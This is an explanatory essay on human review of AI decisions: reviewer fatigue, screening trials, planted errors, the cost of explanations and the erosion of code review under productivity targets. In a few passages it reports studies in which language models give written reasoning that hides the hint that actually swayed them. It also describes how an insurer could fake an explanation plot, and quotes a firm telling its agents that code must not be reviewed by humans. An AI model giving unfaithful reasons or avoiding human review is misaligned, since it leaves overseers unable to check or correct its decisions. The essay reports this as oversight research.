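People can also fail to correct a system because they see nothing wrong with it. The EDPS summarises an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring or lending decisions. Some received no recommendation, while others received one from a system that either was or wasn't designed to reduce bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. In interviews and workshops, the researchers also found that employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had told them to.

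Lighter caseloads alone probably wouldn't fix this. Each recommendation to hire a man over a woman may look reasonable on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of them. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would have trouble finding it even with plenty of time, but an auditor with a spreadsheet could find it quickly. An audit wouldn't address the second finding, though, because employees who think the company wants biased decisions may keep making them.

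Too many warnings can overwhelm someone making only one decision. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the number in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The British regulators who fined Citigroup two years later found that a pop-up had listed 711 warnings. The trader could see only the first few lines without scrolling and could dismiss the whole list without reading it. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

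In this case, the automatic block stopped most of what the warnings were supposed to stop. A single message saying that the order was more than 7,000 times larger than intended would have been hard to ignore, but the software had no access to the intended size. It could have rejected any basket larger than the desk ever trades, and regulators criticised Citigroup for having no such block on the whole order.

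### Breast screening

Human review works much better in breast screening, though how well it works depends on how the clinic uses the software. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

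In the AI-supported group, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with about the same share of false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings. The AI group later had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group. Interval cancers appear between screenings and include some that radiologists missed. The difference may be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the lighter workload caused radiologists to miss many more cancers.

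The trial was a success for people and software working together, but it didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the software. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested that more directly by having 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

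The two results are compatible. In the Swedish trial, the software could improve the outcome by assigning two readers to the riskiest images, even if a radiologist sometimes accepted its mistakes. Useful software is also wrong much less often than the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, so a habit of following it may do little harm in a clinic even if it looks very harmful in a test built around errors. The harm would grow if the software got worse without anyone noticing.

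Radiologists also had an advantage over the coding testers because they still examined the images themselves, while the software marked areas that needed a closer look. The testers saw a command that the agent had already chosen, and approving it was the quickest way to get on with their task. A radiologist who clicks "normal" without looking may also learn of the mistake eventually, since many missed cancers turn up later, whereas a programmer may never learn that she approved something dangerous if it did no harm.

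A German study of about 460,000 women adds another difference, the timing of the warning. Its software could warn a radiologist who had just judged a highly suspicious image to be normal, so the warning couldn't replace the radiologist's own first judgment. It did so in about 1.5% of the examinations read with AI. Only about 5% of the warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, 204 in all, and so many false alarms might have tempted radiologists to ignore them. Perhaps the warnings remained useful because a radiologist got one every 65 examinations or so, instead of 711 at once. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial about AI's overall benefit.

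### Planted errors

Planted errors can test human reviewers as well as AI ones, and airports already use them. The EDPS describes software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. This measures attention and may also improve it, though the EDPS gives no figures for either.

In a 2013 study at an American hospital, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. So even specialists miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. The study used only 50 cancers at one hospital, so the percentages could easily differ elsewhere. People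 who expect many cancers may also report more healthy images as suspicious.

A company might therefore plant enough errors to keep reviewers expecting them. If 1% of genuine decisions are wrong, planting ten errors for every 100 genuine decisions would raise the share of wrong ones in the queue to 10% and add a tenth to the workload. Reaching the 50% in the second part of the hospital study would take 98 planted errors, which would nearly double the workload. A share of 10% may not be enough to improve detection, but a company could test it with half of its reviewers.

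Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, different work or retraining. But a few misses are weak evidence of a problem, because a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors will miss three in a row one time in eight by chance. If another reviewer catches three of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so she could be nearly useless or mediocre. At 360 cases a day with one planted error per 100, she would need more than a working week to review even those 20. The method is better for judging a team or a way of working than for ranking individuals.

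Mitchell and colleagues also worry that employers will use this monitoring for performance evaluations, and that reviewers will then focus on scoring well. If planted errors all look alike, reviewers can learn to spot them without getting better at finding real ones.

### Fewer cases and stated grounds

Every remedy that slows reviewers down has to catch enough extra errors to make up for the cases they no longer read. If the cases come in no particular order:

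> errors caught per hour = cases per hour × error rate × detection rate

Suppose a reviewer of Claude Code prompts catches 17% of the dangerous ones while fresh and 5% once tired. She would then catch as many, on average, from 20 dangerous prompts at the start as from 68 at the end. If a short break restored her to 17%, it would quickly make up for the time it took. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether a break would do that. A direct test would randomly assign people to long sessions, short sessions, or long sessions with breaks, then plant a dangerous command in each session.

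Evidence from other professions gives some support for lighter loads. Patent examiners, for example, did worse work when they had fewer hours per application. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that 112 American primary care clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study didn't randomize the number of reminders, and patients who trigger many of them may be harder to treat. It is also unclear how many of the ignored reminders deserved attention.

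*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often began by checking every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the system tends to misjudge, or about making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. The workshops were small and focused on how people experience the work, so they don't show which approach found more grading errors.

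Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to make reviewers think before they approve. A reviewer could record her own decision before she sees the system's recommendation, or she could answer a question at important moments, such as what assumption her approval rests on. A reviewer who has already written "refuse, wrong account" will at least notice when the software recommends approval. Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and argue for these methods but don't test them.

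In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to make decisions about the nutrition in meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the AI. Customers of review software may therefore prefer the version that catches fewer errors.

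Stating grounds also takes time. If it lengthens a one-minute review to 90 seconds, a reviewer handles 240 cases a day instead of 360. She then catches more errors only if her detection rate rises by more than half, for example from 14% to above 21%. This seems achievable for someone who was barely looking, but a radiologist who already catches 70% of cancers can't improve by half. For reviewers who already catch most errors, it makes more sense to require written grounds only on the riskiest cases.

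The effect could also wear off. Buçinca's participants did the task once, whereas a reviewer at an insurer would have to give her reasons thousands of times a year. By the five-hundredth case, she may be pasting in the same sentence, and her employer would have to plant errors to find out whether the effect had lasted.

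## What explanations cost and whether they improve review

Reviewers handle fewer cases when they have to write down their reasons or read the software's. Whether reading the software's explanations is worth the time depends on what kind they are.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank's software estimates how likely each applicant is to default, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is 20% or more. The average applicant's risk is 10%. One applicant has high card balances, a short credit history and a slightly low income, and the software puts her risk at 30%. The bank could explain the refusal in four ways:

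| Kind | What the bank might write | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | "Card balances too high. Credit history too short." | How much each one mattered |
| Influence scores | "Card balances added 11 percentage points to your risk, credit history 7 and income 2." | What she could do about it |
| Smallest change | "We would have approved you if your card balances had been €3,000 lower." | Other changes that would have worked |
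| Written reasoning | "The applicant depends on credit cards and has had little time to show that she repays them." | Whether the software really decided this way |

Reason codes are stock phrases from a fixed list. A lender with a points table can read them off the table, but a lender with a more complex model usually has to calculate influence scores first and report the largest as codes, which can take a lot of computing even for a two-line notice.

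A bank can also combine the methods. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn influence scores into ordinary prose for call-centre and compliance staff. The prose is easier to read than the scores, but the language model may add a plausible reason that the credit model never used.

Applicants and reviewers need different things from an explanation. An applicant who wants a loan next year would probably find it most useful to know the smallest change that would have got this one approved. A reviewer wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake, so "card balances" may be enough of an explanation if it leads her to check the balances against a bank statement.

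### Dividing the credit among inputs

The usual way to calculate influence scores comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to software in 2017 under the name SHAP. The software first predicts the risk with every combination of the applicant's own data, filling in the rest with data from typical applicants:

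| Data taken from her file | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income | 12% |
| Credit history | 14% |
| Card balances | 18% |
| Credit history and income | 16% |
| Card balances and income | 20% |
| Card balances and credit history | 28% |
| All three | 30% |

High balances add 8 percentage points on their own, but 14 once the software has already counted her short history, because the combination is riskier than either part. It would be arbitrary to choose one figure over the other. Shapley's method considers every order in which the inputs could be added and takes the average:

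> influence of an input = average, over all orders, of (risk after adding the input − risk before adding it)

Credit history comes before card balances in half the orders, so the score for card balances is the average of 8 and 14, which is 11. Credit history adds either 4 or 10, so its score is 7. Income always adds 2, which is its score. The three scores add up to 20, the difference between her risk and the average risk.

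Each input is either in a combination or out of it, so *n* inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Three inputs have eight, and every additional input doubles the number. On a computer that can evaluate 100,000 combinations a second, one exact explanation would take:

| Inputs | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 3 hours |
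| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 127 days |

Banks therefore rarely calculate exact values this way. They can take a random sample of the orders instead. A thousand random orders of 30 inputs need only 31,000 predictions, or about a third of a second. The typical error is:

> typical error = spread of the input's contributions / √(number of orders sampled)

In the example, the card balances' contribution is always 3 points above or below its average of 11, so a thousand orders would give a typical error of about 0.1 points, which is small enough for most purposes. But if two inputs have nearly equal scores, the software might rank them differently from one run to the next, and the lender's notice might then give a different main reason.

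Some models allow shortcuts that still give exact answers. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, Lundberg and colleagues found a method that avoids going through every combination of inputs. In a points table, the effect of one input never depends on the others, so its exact contribution is the applicant's points for that input minus the average points for it.

### Delay, building costs and secrets

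An explanation that takes a third of a second to calculate may be too slow for a card payment that the bank has to approve in a tenth of a second. Evite and colleagues point out that heavy calculations can conflict with the need for speed in trading and fraud detection. The bank can often avoid the delay by deciding first and then calculating explanations only for the payments it blocked. This doesn't work if a person has to read the explanation before the decision takes effect.

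The cost of an explanation system is mostly fixed, because engineers have to write it, test it and update it whenever the model changes. The cost per decision therefore falls as volume rises, even though higher volume makes human review harder. If the system costs €500,000 a year, a bank that makes a million decisions a year pays €0.50 for each, while one that makes 100 million pays €0.005.

Explanations can also reveal how the model works. To copy a simple model that multiplies each of 20 inputs by a weight and adds a constant, a competitor must work out 21 numbers, so it needs the scores of at least 21 applicants. If each explanation lists the weights, a single explanation reveals all of these numbers except the constant. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that certain detailed explanations also make it much faster to copy more complex models. Reason codes reveal far less about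 a model than these detailed explanations do.

Applicants can exploit an explanation too. Someone who learns that the software counts open credit cards may close two of them without becoming more likely to repay. If she pays off her debts instead, the bank gains a better customer. The bank should therefore worry mainly about inputs that people can change without changing their risk of default.

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential, and cost and speed as secondary limits on what was practical. But getting a reason they could understand affected whether they trusted and used a system at all.

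### Reading

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At 240 words a minute:

> reading time = 200 words / 240 words per minute = 50 seconds

Suppose a developer charges €10 per million tokens, or word pieces, that its language model writes. A 200-word explanation is roughly 270 tokens, so writing a million explanations would cost about €2,700. Reading them would take almost 13,900 hours and cost about €417,000 at €30 an hour, even if writing them were free.

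If reading an explanation adds 50 seconds to a one-minute review, a reviewer's output falls from 360 cases a day to 196. To catch as many errors as before, she would have to raise her detection rate by 83%, for example from 14% to 26%. Her output would stay the same if the explanation saved her 50 seconds of other work, such as searching the file for the relevant page. A five-word reason code takes about one second to read, so a much smaller improvement in detection would make up for the added time.

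### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

A bank can avoid much of this expense by using a model that people can read directly, though such a model may make worse predictions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that there is often no such loss of accuracy. She wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful items such as income and age.

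Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Florida, Rudin and her colleagues matched its accuracy with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. Her group also entered a 2018 competition to predict defaults on home-equity loans, and its readable model did about as well as black-box models.

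Rudin also objects to explaining a black box afterwards. If the explanation always matched the model, the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and wouldn't need the model. So the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the reader can't tell when. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

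She admits that good readable models can take a lot of computing and expert effort to find. Evite and colleagues, however, write that financial institutions report that their most accurate models are typically the least transparent. But they also cite work by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas, who compared credit models on over 50,000 real exposures in 2023. The best black box earned 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points more a year on the money lent than the best readable model.

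On loans of €10,000, that gap comes to €15 to €20 per loan each year, while fifty seconds of a reviewer's time costs about €0.42. Where a readable model is less profitable, the lost return can be much larger than the cost of having someone read an explanation. In Rudin's examples, the loss is close to zero. A bank can only find out which situation it is in by building both kinds of model and comparing them on its own data.

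Part of a complex model's advantage may come from unusual data rather than complexity. Evite and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Tobias Berg and colleagues in which data such as a customer's operating system and email provider predicted defaults about as well as a credit score, or better. A readable model could use the same data, but the lender would then have to tell a customer that her email provider counted against her.

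Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data and weaker for posts, photographs and contracts. For example, nobody has a set of three rules that can replace a language model in judging whether a post is a threat or a joke.

### Persuasion without better judgement

Few people who design explanations test whether they help anyone. According to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 126 (0.7%) backed their claims with tests on people.

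In one of the larger recent experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The screeners saw either no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons.

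When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if GPT-4 gave reasons. On objective criteria, which screeners could check against the entry, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version with 3,002 decisions, found that both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, but that adding reasons to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the 2026 version only the bare recommendations improved decisions, while the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have let through.

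The reasons may have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that both AI groups agreed with the model about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for people who never saw its recommendations. The benchmark was also the opinion of four experts, and a rejected entry might have failed even if the experts liked it. The experiment is good evidence that written reasons can persuade people, but weaker evidence about how much harm this does.

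Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues report a smaller effect in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In 2025 they asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw SHAP influence scores. The researchers set the AI to be right only half the time.

On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once across the 12 cars, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. The published averages and correlations imply about 1.14 of these harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

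Matschak and colleagues put more weight on how transparent the AI seemed to participants. In their statistical model, perceived transparency had a direct effect of −0.255 on harmful changes, so it helped people resist bad advice. But it also made people trust the AI more and hold it more responsible for the result, with a combined effect of +0.428. The net effect was +0.173, towards more harmful changes. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but not people's impressions of them, so participants who were already inclined to trust the AI may also have found it clearer. An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question also does no better than chance, and few companies would knowingly use one.

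In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople judged skin images with AI help. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that here, too, adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

### When people can check the explanation

Ruth Cohen and colleagues got opposite results from two kinds of task, which SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes in detail. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Some saw the AI's answer with its estimated probability of being right, and others saw it with a language model's explanation:

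| | With a probability | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's mistakes that people corrected | 37.5% | 16.2% |
| Logic: AI's mistakes that people corrected | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Logic: questions answered correctly | 47.0% | 72.5% |

Each group had only about 20 people, and the difference in corrected mistakes on the puzzles narrowly missed statistical significance. But there is a plausible reason for the reversal. A reader who is told that an argument confuses correlation with cause can go back to the argument and check. A verbal account of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture, so people may judge it only by whether it sounds sensible.

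Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had proposed this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), after five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right:

> people check if: expected gain from catching a mistake > effort of the easiest way to check

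An explanation helps if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. In a maze task, people followed fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. The explanation made little difference when people could easily solve the maze themselves. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the reward for being right was larger.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Following the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer without doing either.

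The same reasoning fits the competition entries, where written reasons had extra influence only on the subjective criteria, which are hard to check. A reviewer with a loan file can check in ten seconds whether "the address on the application differs from the one on the debt record". If she reads only that the applicant "shows a pattern of financial stress", she has to go through the whole file or accept the software's claim unchecked.

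Whether an explanation improves decisions also depends on how accurate the software is:

> share of right decisions = AI's accuracy × share of right advice followed + (1 − AI's accuracy) × share of wrong advice corrected

On the visual puzzles, people followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers when it gave an explanation and 75.8% when it gave a probability. If those rates and the correction rates in the table stayed the same for other AIs, probabilities would give better results below an accuracy of about 72%, and explanations above it:

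| AI's accuracy | Right decisions with probabilities | Right decisions with explanations | Wrong advice left uncorrected, probabilities | Wrong advice left uncorrected, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 62.5% | 83.8% |
| 95% | 74% | 81% | 62.5% | 83.8% |

When an AI is very accurate, a persuasive explanation mostly stops people from overruling good advice. A manager who measures only the share of correct decisions would prefer the explanation, even though it leads reviewers to miss more of the mistakes they are there to catch. The two groups' rates come from small samples, so the 72% is only a rough illustration.

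Explanations can also teach reviewers. *Contrastive* explanations compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that such explanations can improve people's own decisions. A reviewer who learns why credit files with little history mislead the software may catch similar mistakes later without reading another explanation.

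*Explaining Away AI Insights* (Smith School of Business) describes an experiment in which only half the participants asked for an explanation, and they asked less often when the adviser was an AI. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people undervalued explanations even when these improved their accuracy by adding to what they already knew. A firm that makes explanations optional may therefore see low demand and conclude that they are useless, when its reviewers don't recognise which ones would help.

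### When the stated reason isn't the real one

An explanation that is easy to check can still mislead a reviewer if it isn't faithful to how the decision was made. Suppose the software refused an applicant because of her postcode but gave her card balances as the reason. The reviewer checks the balances, finds them correct, and approves the refusal.

The smallest change is the easiest kind of explanation to test, because the bank can rerun the case with card balances €3,000 lower. If the model then approves the loan, the change would work, though other inputs may also have mattered.

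Influence plots are easier to fake. Huang and Hooker describe how an insurer could hide age discrimination in a partial dependence plot, a common graph of how a model's predictions change with one input. To draw it, the software gives every customer in the data the same age, averages the predicted risks, and repeats this for other ages. This creates some impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The insurer can alter the model's predictions for these customers until the plot looks flat, while barely changing those for real customers.

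Many SHAP calculations also mix one customer's data with another's, which can produce impossible customers. Huang and Hooker recommend checking what the model does to groups of real customers. An insurer could do this without trusting the plot by comparing the prices it charges drivers of different ages who have otherwise similar records.

Written reasoning is harder to test because it can't be rerun to check that it produces the answer. Researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions the effect. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for choosing it. The researchers checked 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the pattern.

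Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in 2025, including models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

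These figures set a limit on what a reviewer can catch by reading. If the postcode changed 1,000 loan decisions and the written reasons mentioned it in 250 of them, even a perfect reader would find only a quarter of the affected cases. She might find the rest by comparing refusal rates between postcodes, but the explanations wouldn't help her do that.

Other tests had more favourable results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment later in 2025 with hints too complicated for the models to use without working through them in writing. The models nearly always revealed that they had used the hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting hints. For example, they asked whether one place is south of another, then asked the same question with the places swapped. GPT-4o mini justified contradictory answers in 13% of pairs of questions,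 but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

So written reasoning may be a good guide when a decision takes many steps, but a poor one when a simple cue, such as a name or a postcode, can sway the model, as can easily happen with loan refusals. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. A bank would have to repeat the test on its own system by changing one detail in real files, running each version several times to rule out random variation, and counting how often the written reasons mention a detail that changed the result.

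### When a reason is worth its cost

Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist, and Mason Kortz, a lawyer, proposed a way to decide when to demand an explanation in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They looked at when American law and ordinary social practice already expect people to explain themselves, and found three conditions:

1. Somebody acted on the decision, and it affected a person other than the decision maker.
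2. Knowing whether the decision was wrong would be useful, for example because someone could correct it or compensate the person.
3. There is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as doubtful data, a strange result or distrust of the decision maker.

A refused mortgage meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the applicant has evidence that the bank used the wrong file. An emergency braking decision that hurt nobody probably meets neither of the first two. Doshi-Velez and Kortz want firms to explain which factors mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why two similar cases ended differently, without having to publish their code. Firms can answer all three questions by running the model on altered or comparable cases, although this may require a separate system built for the purpose.

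They also accept that other evidence is sometimes better, such as statistics when the concern is discrimination, or a mathematical guarantee for a narrow technical task.

The weakness of their test is that someone who gets no reason may have no grounds for suspicion. If a bank counts somebody else's old debt against an applicant and never tells her, she can't dispute it. A reason code would tell her, and it costs almost nothing to send. So there is a good case for giving everyone with a serious refusal a short reason, and saving the expensive explanation for people who dispute the decision.

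Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 people a year and 3,000 of them object. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each detailed explanation, reviewing the disputed cases takes 500 hours, while reviewing all the refusals would take about 16,700. The bank has to keep each refused applicant's data and the version of the model that made the decision, because it can't reconstruct the decision later without them.

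Most of the experiments tested the person making the decision, so they are weak evidence against giving reasons to the person affected by it. A paragraph that makes a reviewer too trusting could still help an applicant, who knows whether the debt is hers and has a strong motive to check. But if the paragraph isn't faithful, it could also mislead her into giving up a good case. A bank could give the applicant the tested reason and show the reviewer the paragraph only after the reviewer has made her own judgement.

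Each organisation can test whether its reviewers should read explanations before deciding. It can give explanations to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, plant the same known errors in both groups' queues, and count the errors each group catches per hour and the good decisions it overturns. If the group with explanations does worse, the organisation can shorten the explanations, limit them to claims reviewers can check, or stop asking reviewers to read them.

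## Whether competition does remove explanation and review

A firm may stop human review because a rival has undercut it, as in the two-firm game. Review can also disappear because managers set a target that counts only output, staff find it easier to click "approve", or the software becomes harder to explain. The cause matters because a law that binds every competitor won't do much if reviewers are bored. There is fairly good evidence about pressure inside firms and some about AI developers, but very little about competition between the firms that use AI.

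### A company told to double its output

The most detailed record of review under pressure comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the company's several hundred engineers and set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

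*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more developers were also contributing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

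The table shows how review changed. The last two columns assume that the company made 100 changes before and 310 afterwards, and that the percentages apply to the same two periods:

| Changes with | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
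| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, and commented on about two-thirds more changes. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled.

He et al. count a review as substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment. The fall from 39% to 21% may overstate the loss, because a good change may not need a comment, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small mistakes that a colleague would have mentioned.

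The company also had a growing queue. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from the first edit to the merge. That figure fell in early 2026, mainly because more changes skipped careful human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the rush. Towards the end of the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

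Reduced human review didn't lead to an obvious collapse in quality. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. After merging AI-written code, developers opened more follow-up pull requests, but bug fixes didn't increase significantly more than new features did.

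These measures are fairly crude. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, so counting reverts misses undiscovered security holes. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, more than any other type, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these requests fixed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. Records of outages and security incidents would be more informative, as would planting known faults in the queue.

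The case is also weak evidence about competition. The company may have set its target because it feared its rivals, or just because its managers were enthusiastic about AI. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure what competitors were doing. They could tie only a small rise in output, about 10%, to the date of the announcement. Most of the increase came later, as individual developers used AI more. A company with the same tools and no target might have ended up with equally overloaded reviewers, but the study has no such company for comparison.

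The company is also not typical, since it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, where AI helped most. Still, the case shows that a firm can move much of its code review from people to AI in less than a year. The official target was based on the number of merged changes, so managers could see the gain in output without seeing that people were reading a smaller share of the code.

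### Review without rivals

Programmers elsewhere describe similar problems. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Developers blamed the extra review work partly on productivity pressure, but also on the size and number of AI-assisted pull requests and on authors who took too little responsibility for them. Some reviewers responded by reviewing superficially or skipping reviews.

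In the survey, 71% of developers said they now focus more on higher-level questions such as design and intent, so a fall in comments may partly reflect better use of their attention. Those who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up, but the teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt it, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and the most frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

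Open-source software is a useful comparison because many of its projects depend on volunteers and don't sell a product. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found many AI-written pull requests on public projects received no review. Volume can evidently overwhelm reviewers even on projects that don't compete for customers.

Many of these projects have responded with stricter rules. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that reviewers were generally willing to look at AI-written code if it came with a reason for the change, evidence of testing,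 and a person who would answer questions and maintain it.

The difference may be that a volunteer can reject a stranger's code without missing a target. The software company wanted its own developers' changes to ship. Some firms go much further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review of every pull request. The contrast fits the argument about competition, but two organisations picked for their opposite policies can't establish it.

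### Loan officers who didn't want to know

People may also avoid an explanation because of what they might learn from it. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how Chan tested this in the main part of the lending experiment. Acting as loan officers, participants decided how to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

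Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid, which brought their interests closer to the lender's. Chan found that the second group was more likely to look at the AI's ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender.

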